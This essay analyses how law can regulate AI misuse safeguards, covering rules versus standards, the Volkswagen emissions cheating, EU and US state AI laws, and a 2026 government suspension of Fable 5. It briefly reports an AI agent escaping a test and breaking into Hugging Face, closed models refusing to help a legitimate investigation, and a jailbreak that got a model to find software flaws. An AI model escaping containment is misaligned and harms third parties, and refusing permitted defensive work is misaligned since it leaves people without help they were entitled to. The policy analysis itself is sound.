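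A duty to log requests also comes close to passing the test, because an attacker who uses a hosted model can disguise a request but can't avoid sending it. Records matter most when misuse is spread over several requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who use a well-guarded model only for tasks that look innocent and a weaker, unguarded one for the rest. Each request may look innocent on its own, so a developer would have to examine them together, and would still see only the part of the project that went through its own model.

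Logs help prevent harm only if someone acts on them. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, and Gleave blames a lack of internal monitoring. The duty to keep records could stay fixed for years, but the methods for searching them would have to keep changing. The duty would also cover only hosted models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that usage logging and terms of service don't carry over to an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

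Limits on access, such as offering a model's riskiest abilities only to approved organisations, are the hardest of these rules to get around by persuasion, because outsiders can't prompt the model at all. An attacker must get approved, steal access or find a substitute. One substitute is an open-weight model, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that switching to one replaces usage fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking the results. Safeguards on open models can also help a little, since *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that even removable ones may deter opportunists who lack the skill to remove them.

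*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also models what a delay is worth. If defenders put protections in place at an average rate of μ a year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that defenders get there first within t years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

In one example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). The chance that defenders win within a year is 11%. If defenders needed only six months, it would be 33%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a six-month lead over open models does little for a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch.

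Access limits can also slow defenders. Gleave says that when OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help. An access rule therefore needs a quick way to approve legitimate users, or it will reduce μ as well as λ.

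## Should the law fix the method, the result or the process?

A few safeguards, such as logging, are hard for attackers to get around, so a law can name them with little risk. Most safeguards need frequent changes, as spam filters do. For those, lawmakers must decide how much of the duty to fix in the law and how much to leave for a regulator, a court or the developer to decide later.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

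*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between what lawyers call rules and standards mainly as a matter of cost. A speed limit is a rule, because legislators settle its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court settles its content after an accident. "Open duty" is a clearer name for this kind of standard, which has nothing to do with technical standards.

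A speed limit costs more to create, because somebody has to study the roads and pick a number. An open duty costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would accept and courts have to work it out case by case. People are also more likely to do what lawmakers want if they can find out cheaply what that is. Deciding in advance therefore pays off for conduct that happens often and in much the same way. In its simplest form, it is worthwhile if

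n × s > C

where n is the number of times people apply the law, s is what each of them saves by knowing its content beforehand, and C is the extra cost of working out that content.

This calculation leaves out an opponent who studies the law to get around what it requires. Such an opponent reduces n, because the rule is useful only until attackers make it obsolete. Suppose a detailed rule on safeguards costs an extra $2 million to write and saves $50,000 in legal advice and disputes each time a developer releases a model. If developers release 100 models a year, the result depends on how long the rule lasts:

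| Rule stays useful for | Releases covered | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 300 | $13 million saved |
| One year | 100 | $3 million saved |
| Three months | 25 | $750,000 lost |

These invented figures ignore the harm attackers do between the day the rule stops working and the day its replacement arrives.

Publishing a rule is also less valuable when there is an adversary. A speed limit works because drivers read the sign. Developers must maintain AI safeguards, but attackers can read the law too. A published list of blocked words helps attackers, but they can do little with the knowledge that developers must keep logs.

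An open duty, such as "take reasonable care to prevent misuse", gives attackers nothing specific to study. A court can also judge the developer by the attacks known when the misuse happened. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and no developer could pay for the damage if its model helped kill thousands of people. Until a court rules, developers must guess how much care is enough.

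Legislators who worry about loopholes tend to add detail. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A ten-page rule closes the gaps its drafters thought of, but it is as fixed as a one-line rule.

### Naming the method

A prescriptive requirement is easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a developer keeps logs without knowing anything about jailbreaks. Developers know what they have to do, and none can gain an advantage by persuading the regulator that doing less would be reasonable.

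Such a rule can be worth having even if it is imprecise. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why technology laws fail, gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. The limit bans some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but people can follow it and police can enforce it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. The limit is a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what lawmakers care about. The article uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws that rely on a proxy that doesn't work.

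The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete in less than six years because it defined the equipment it covered in great detail. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and required royalties on the sale of equipment that made digital copies of music, but the Act's definitions excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover a device that copied music from a hard drive, and acknowledged that this reading would make the Act largely ineffective.

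The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a closer parallel to AI safeguards because it involved an adversary. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circle, so that legally it was never in orbit. The Soviets wanted the missile because it could evade American early-warning systems. Completing the orbit was a surface feature, like a suspicious word in a spam message, which they could give up and still hit the target. In 1979, 12 years after the treaty, the two countries agreed on a ban that named these missiles. By then the United States had extended its warning systems to detect them, which it could do without Soviet consent.

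A bad proxy can also produce false positives, where the law covers more conduct than it should. An American computer crime law bans access "without authorization", which, read literally, makes it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Before courts narrowed the law, prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms or an employer's policy.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating a law's purpose in its text. A stated purpose helps a court interpret ambiguous wording, but it may not help when the wording is clear and turns out to be wrong. A Senate report explained the purpose of the Audio Home Recording Act, but the court still rejected the music industry's creative readings because they contradicted the Act's plain language.

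Machine learning creates a further difficulty for rules about method. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider a ban on using race as an input to AI systems. A model could still learn to discriminate by using information that correlates with race, such as postcodes. The ban could even make discrimination worse if it stopped developers from checking for it.

### Requiring a result

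A performance-based requirement avoids some of these problems because the developer can change its method without asking permission, and the regulator needn't know which defence is best. The EU's fraud ceilings for payment firms work this way.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks regulators have accepted this argument too readily. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he argues that the reasons for preferring these rules are still largely theoretical, and that the rules work badly when regulators can't define, measure or monitor the result. His summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), describes four problems: companies still fight the rules in court, some cheat, some meet the test without serving its purpose, and regulators may measure one goal while firms sacrifice another.

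American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open, and companies made bottles that adults couldn't easily open either. Frustrated adults then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test that adults could open the bottles. A legal limit on successful jailbreaks without a limit on false positives would repeat this mistake, because people blocked from ordinary work would have a reason to move to a less protected model.

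Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of cheating. To be sold in the United States, a diesel car had to keep its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, below a limit in a laboratory test, where it ran on rollers while instruments measured the exhaust. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars with such software were sold in the United States.

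American law already banned "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that disables pollution controls, so Volkswagen's cheating didn't depend on a loophole. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test any vehicle under conditions that drivers would normally meet. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that the agency used its road tests on heavy trucks because diesel cars produced far less than 1% of vehicle emissions. This was a sensible use of a limited budget if manufacturers were honest, but it left a dishonest manufacturer plenty of room to cheat on diesel cars.

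Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the results in May 2014. The company recalled cars later that year, but their emissions improved little. It admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Some of the cars sold since the 2009 model year had no agency-approved repair until July 2017. The exposure window for the oldest cars was therefore about eight years, including more than three after regulators had good evidence.

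The agency had seen this trick in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass a laboratory test but pollute more on long journeys, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The test averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load but left out extended driving on the open road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines released over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In 1998, the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, or less than $83 for each extra ton.

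The settlements also introduced new limits that applied across a wide range of speeds and loads. DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing* records that regulators gradually extended these tests to other kinds of engine, including marine ones. But regulators improved the test mainly where companies had already beaten it. The agency continued to test diesel cars only on rollers, and Volkswagen began cheating about ten years after the truck settlements.

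A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA made its tests less predictable. In a letter to car manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told them to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions, but did not say which conditions. The existing regulation allowed this, so the agency did not have to change the legal text.

AI safeguards would be harder to regulate than car emissions. Volkswagen's regulators faced a dishonest company, but an AI regulator would have to deal with attackers as well as developers who want to pass the test. Even an honest developer could mislead the regulator, because work on the kinds of attack in the test can leave other attacks untouched. Anyone with the right equipment could also measure a car's exhaust on the road, while much successful misuse of AI goes unrecorded. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal penalties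 and civil claims, or about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States, but the threat of a large penalty works best if companies expect to be caught.

### Requiring a process

Regulators can require a process when they can't measure the result. Coglianese and Crum recommend this for AI because AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for any regulator to write one set of limits for all of it. Under their scheme, firms would identify possible harms, plan how to reduce them, test the plan and correct it. Regulators could inspect the records, and the law could require outside audits. They compare this approach to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but needs someone to hold it.

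Management-based rules have worked in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and less food poisoning after food companies had to plan for contamination. But attackers, unlike chemicals and bacteria, can study a company's plan and look for gaps. Planning may also save a factory money by showing it how to use less of a chemical, whereas finding a jailbreak mostly gives a developer more work. The evidence that management-based rules work is therefore stronger for accidents than for attacks.

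Coglianese and Crum's argument from variety also applies less to safeguards against weapons misuse, which cover a fairly narrow set of requests. They accept that prescriptive rules can help with a well-specified risk, and suggest, for example, that the law might require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions on self-harm.

A common failure of management-based rules is paper compliance, in which a firm produces the required documents but changes little else. Under the earlier invented clause, "Review misuse every quarter, act on the findings and keep records", a developer could hold four meetings a year, change one setting after each and file four reports. An auditor who read only the reports would find nothing wrong, no matter how many attacks were getting through.

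Some developers could comply in good faith with a legal duty to update their defences and still not improve them. Most attempts to update the CAITLYN defence produced no new rules, and retraining malware detectors on their own labels made them worse. The duty can ensure that developers try to update, but somebody still has to attack the system to find out whether the updates help.

Auditors could carry out some of those attacks themselves, and the law could impose stricter duties when the results are poor. Coglianese and Crum suggest more frequent monitoring for AI systems with a bad record, and even requiring the firm to get the regulator's approval for its plan. These powers make it harder for firms to comply only on paper, but the regulator then needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Mueller and Yoo (2025) note in *Taking Standards Seriously* that companies have offered new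 AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year, which few public bodies can match.

### Following a standard that changes

If public bodies can't hire enough experts, the law can use the work of experts outside government by referring to a technical standard. A static reference names a particular edition, so the legal duty stays the same when a new edition appears. With a dynamic reference, such as Nevada's to the current version of the payment card standard, the duty changes automatically. In theory, dynamic references are best able to keep up with a changing threat.

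A dynamic reference to a private standard gives a private body some power over the future content of the law. American courts have sometimes refused to allow this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected most strongly to giving such power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the firms they would bind. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to use a private company's financial projections because the Commission kept the final decision. State courts differ on whether a legislature can adopt future versions of a private code. Apart from the constitutional problem, a federal rule bars agencies from incorporating future editions by reference.

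The safest course legally is for a public agency to approve each new edition of a standard, but approval takes time. Suppose the methods in a standard lose half their effectiveness every six months and the standards body revises them every three months. If each edition takes effect at once, the methods average 85% of their original effectiveness. If an agency needs nine months to approve each edition, the average falls to 30%. Developers may adopt a new edition early, but the law can't require them to until the agency approves it.

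An agency could speed up urgent changes by letting a new edition take effect immediately for a few months while it decides whether to keep it. That would keep the final decision under public control, but developers might have to build a safeguard that the agency later rejects.

Mueller and Yoo prefer to keep private standards voluntary. They argue that companies, academics and civil society groups, working together in standards bodies, can draw on more expertise than a regulator, revise their work faster and reach across borders. They describe this as a "second-best" approach, to be judged against real governments, which are often slow and short of expertise. They admit that companies may ignore a voluntary standard or choose the standards body with the weakest requirements. Their main answer is that the threat of regulation, along with public criticism, will push companies to do better.

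Liability adds to that pressure. If an AI system injures someone, a court can treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not necessarily proof, that the developer took reasonable care. An open-ended duty of care can therefore follow a private standard as it changes, even if no law refers to the standard's latest version, because each court looks at the version that applied when the developer acted. This pressure works best on developers that have a reputation to protect and enough money to be worth suing. Developers with neither may have little reason to adopt the standard, and attackers can switch to their models.

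Companies can also capture a standards body that is formally open to everyone. Mueller and Yoo note that large companies employ specialists who work only on standards and can respond to every proposal. Few charities or universities can afford such staff. A large company may favour a requirement that costs it little and its smaller rivals a lot, and outsiders may not understand the technology well enough to notice. Mueller and Yoo think standards bodies can manage the problem through better design and government support.

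Regulatory capture is particularly worrying for safeguards because many of the choices aren't technical. Somebody has to decide how many biologists a classifier may wrongly block to stop one dangerous request. Companies know more than anyone about what their classifiers can do, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Licensed regulators and laws that adapt

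Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose keeping those public decisions with governments and leaving private experts to find the methods. A government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor its customers and penalise violations. Governments would audit the private regulators and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce new tools, such as software that automatically samples and checks a bank's transactions. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a scheme could cover.

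The scheme could allow more frequent revisions, since a private regulator wouldn't need a new statute to change its requirements. But AI companies would choose and pay the regulator, so it would have a commercial reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own mortgage securities and could shop around for the highest ones. Licensing is meant to prevent this, so the scheme depends on how well governments can judge results.

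A government that licenses private regulators and judges them by results would have very few results to judge for weapons misuse. Suppose a good regulator oversees ten developers, each with a 1% chance of a serious incident every year, while a lax one allows a 3% chance. After five years, the good regulator has a 61% chance of a clean record and the lax one still has a 22% chance. A government that renewed licences based on these records would keep many lax regulators and dismiss some good ones. It would do better to test the safeguards by attacking them itself, but that would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to provide. The problem is smaller for frequent harms such as fraud, where a few months of data can reveal a bad regulator.

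Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, would instead make public law easier to revise. He assessed eight EU laws on digital technology, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against 14 criteria for adaptability. About three-quarters of the laws require some data collection on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Formal reviews typically come every three to five years. Six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a review optional, and in all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. In Schrepel's view, the laws can detect problems but can't adapt to them.

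He proposes keeping basic principles in the main law and moving technical thresholds into secondary rules that officials can change faster. Regulators would receive continuous, machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could start a review when a measurement crossed a set threshold. Regulators would also share what they learned across different laws.

His count shows what the eight laws contain, but he doesn't test whether more adaptable laws work better. The automatic trigger is the proposal most relevant to adversaries because it stops officials from ignoring bad news. If a rule required a review whenever testers broke a safeguard in under an hour, for example, officials couldn't wait until the next scheduled date. The threshold would itself be a proxy, though, and companies would have a reason to keep measurements just short of triggering a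 review. Companies with the power to start reviews could also use it to press for weaker rules, and they can usually afford more lawyers than a civil society group.

Schrepel also argues that specific rules must be allowed to lapse so that the system as a whole can survive. A law could give each technical requirement an expiry date, which would clear out obsolete lists of banned words. But a logging duty that still worked would also expire, and if officials couldn't agree on a replacement in time, developers would be free to stop keeping logs.

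## What do current AI laws hold fixed?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly don't freeze safeguards in place, though critics often complain that statutes do. They fix which developers have duties, which documents those developers must write and how soon they must report an incident. They hardly mention particular safeguards, and none requires a classifier or sets a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Developers decide most of the rest and can later strengthen or weaken it.

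### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must also defend these systems against several listed types of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

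Article 15's list of attacks is fixed, but its categories are broad enough to include attacks that nobody has invented yet. The article is in effect a performance-based requirement with no numerical threshold. A provider can replace its defences without asking anyone, but it can't tell exactly how good they have to be. The Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards, which are late.

Most of the jailbreaks that worry governments involve general-purpose models, which come under other articles. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

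The meaning of "state of the art" changes as testers improve, so a developer couldn't rely indefinitely on a set of attacks from 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes a passage from the Commission's guidelines that also requires developers to keep assessing risk throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Article 55 is therefore close to an open-ended duty, and the Commission and the courts will settle much of its content later.

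The Act does set one numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments get at least three months to object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't.

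### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter is mainly a management-based requirement. Each signatory writes a framework that divides its models into risk tiers, sets out the safeguards for each tier and explains how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

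One measure in the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. The Code doesn't specify how long a safeguard should hold, or against whom.

METR's template shows how much the Code leaves to developers. One of its tiers begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR tells developers that the Code doesn't prescribe this definition and that they may choose another. METR designed the template mainly around the Code but warns that it may not comply fully. It also says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore comply with the Code on paper while having weak safeguards, although the Commission could still find that the developer had breached Article 55.

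The timetable has a gap too. Under the template, a developer reviews its framework at least once a year and reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly reassessment if the model's abilities, tendencies and possible uses haven't changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, even though attackers may have improved a great deal in that time. A new universal jailbreak should still trigger a reassessment if it undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, but the developer would have to know about the jailbreak and agree that it undermines them.

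### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches matters such as setting danger thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. It must follow that framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

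Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents the law counts as critical involve actual harm. A developer that discovers a universal jailbreak before anyone has been hurt generally doesn't have to report it to the state and faces no deadline for fixing it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to drop that prohibition, which was the part that most directly required safeguards to work.

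Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors try to break the safeguards or mainly check that developers followed their own procedures. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its safety policy, but it covers only procedure.

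| Law or code | Main legal form | What the text fixes | What developers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Performance-based | Which systems are high-risk, types of attack | Defences, and for now what level is "appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Performance-based and management-based | Compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Safeguards and, within the state of the art, tests |
| Code of Practice | Management-based | Review dates, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Risk tiers, safeguards, acceptable risk |
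| SB 53 | Management-based | Compute and revenue thresholds, reporting deadlines | Danger thresholds, safeguards, tests |
| RAISE Act | Management-based | Revenue threshold, 72-hour reports | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| SB 315 | Management-based | Annual audits from 2028 | The safeguards under audit |

(Reporting deadlines and audits are prescriptive requirements within these laws, but they don't prescribe a safeguard.)

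The laws are alike partly because they have a common source. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators therefore left safeguards flexible at least partly because flexible bills could pass, which is a different reason from wanting to keep up with attackers. This helps explain why the laws demand so little in return for the flexibility.

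### Thresholds that go out of date

The complaint that AI law is frozen is much stronger when applied to definitions. Schrepel, whose study of EU digital laws also found them slow to adapt, makes this case in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*. The Act's duties originally depended on where people used an AI system, such as in hiring or policing. Legislators had to add a separate set of rules when ChatGPT and similar models arrived, because people could use them for almost anything. Schrepel expects the Act's broad definition of AI to become outdated too. He also considers delegated acts slow in practice and often politicised, so the Commission's power to change the compute threshold may help less than it seems to.

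Compute thresholds go out of date because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold gain in efficiency as an example of baseline progress. If efficiency tripled every year, a 2028 model could match a 2026 model that took just over 10²⁶ operations to train, using only a ninth as many. California's law would cover the 2026 model but not the 2028 one, although both would be equally useful to an attacker. Only the state legislature can change the threshold, though a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

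The revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a company with little revenue can still release a very capable model, and attackers can switch to it. An outdated threshold therefore increases the number of alternatives that developers have no legal duty to protect, without weakening the safeguards on the best-protected models.

### How fast each layer changes

| Document | Start | Result | Time taken |
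|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposed in April 2021 | In force in August 2024 | 3 years and 3 months |
| EU standards for high-risk systems | Requested in May 2023 | Due in April 2025, then planned for late 2026 | About 3½ years, if on the later schedule |
| Code of Practice | Drafting began in September 2024 | Published in July 2025 | 9 months |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Version 3.0 in February 2026 | Four new versions between April and July 2026 | 27 to 43 days between versions |

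The EU's standards were meant to supply technical detail and keep it current, but the delay to their first edition created pressure to change the law itself. In November 2025, 15 months after the law came into force, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 15, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The purpose was to give companies more time, not to respond to a new attack.

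Anthropic's policy has changed much faster. The second version came 13 months after the first, but versions 3.1 to 3.4 took effect on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Most of these changes had little to do with attackers. Anthropic (2026) says the 2 April update clarified two points, including the definition of AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The 29 April version gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May the company revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. In July it revised the AI research threshold again and changed several rules about risk reports.

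According to its changelog, none of the four versions of Anthropic's policy changed the safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic can amend the policy without waiting for a legislature, and it can retrain a classifier without amending the policy. The number of versions is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the company responds to attacks.

The policy does set a minimum for those safeguards. Anthropic says it will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced in 2025. This promise is weaker than it sounds because, with detection decay, a new classifier could match the original today and still let through far more attacks than the original did in 2025. Anthropic expects to exceed this minimum but says it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

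### When companies weaken their own rules

A company that can strengthen its framework in a month can also weaken it that quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but Anthropic's published policies support the finding about Anthropic.

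Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most advanced models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

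Anthropic has also loosened some smaller rules when it was convenient. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later Anthropic applied that standard to a model for the first time.

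These changes may have been sensible. Anthropic says the three-month deadline led staff to test often rather than well, and that skilled insiders weren't central to the dangers the security standard was meant to address. GovAI says other companies may use the larger change in version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic won't keep. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained powers in April 2026, so not every change has been a retreat.

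The best reply to the objection is that developers can no longer weaken a framework quietly. California requires them to publish and explain the change, and until they make it, they can be penalised for ignoring the old text. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This suggests the laws had some effect, although the institute adds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

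The duty to explain changes under California's SB 53 doesn't necessarily apply to the Anthropic policy that most people read, because Anthropic says it handles such laws in separate compliance documents where their requirements differ from its policy. California's approach may also encourage vagueness, since a developer that promises to stop 99% of attacks runs a much greater risk of a penalty than one that promises "appropriate safeguards". The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

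The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to set the standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is broadly right about US state laws, which mostly require developers to describe their practices and follow them. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the European Commission judge whether they have done so. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will judge.

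In September 2026, a coalition that included FAR.AI asked the Senate for mandatory federal standards and independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026).

### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would move decisions about safeguards from developers to federal agencies, which would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have six months to develop and publish the hazard scale with the Department of Energy's laboratories and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The proposal is unsigned and doesn't name an issuing organisation, so its political support is hard to judge.

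The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories handling each kind of germ. Its hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and test whether the safeguards match the risk.

Anthropic has already tried something similar. Its first policy, in 2023, borrowed the idea of biosafety levels and attached lists of required controls to "AI Safety Levels". The company still uses those levels for its current models, but it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic benefits from the extra freedom, so its judgement isn't neutral. But fixed controls are better suited to germs than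 to attackers, who can study the precautions against them. A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, if someone finds a better way to use it.

The proposal doesn't specify what each level of the hazard scale would require, so it is unclear whether the scale would hold safeguards fixed. If the levels list technical measures, the agencies will have to revise them often, and the proposal sets no schedule for revisions. If each level instead describes a result, such as resisting a skilled team for a stated time, the text could stay the same for much longer. The six-month deadline looks optimistic in either case, because the EU's standards bodies missed a deadline of almost two years.

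*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers. In the July version, described in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers could still choose and revise their methods, but the verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

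The White House hasn't waited for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, more than a year before Illinois's audits begin. In June, the government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

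## What happened when a government demanded that a jailbreak be closed?

The order that took Fable 5 off the market came three days after the model's release, much sooner than anyone could have amended an AI law. But it came with no published standard for what Anthropic had to fix.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the US government had helped test those safeguards before launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and several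 private organisations.

Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order placing export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

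Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with safeguards that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* calls "US-approved".

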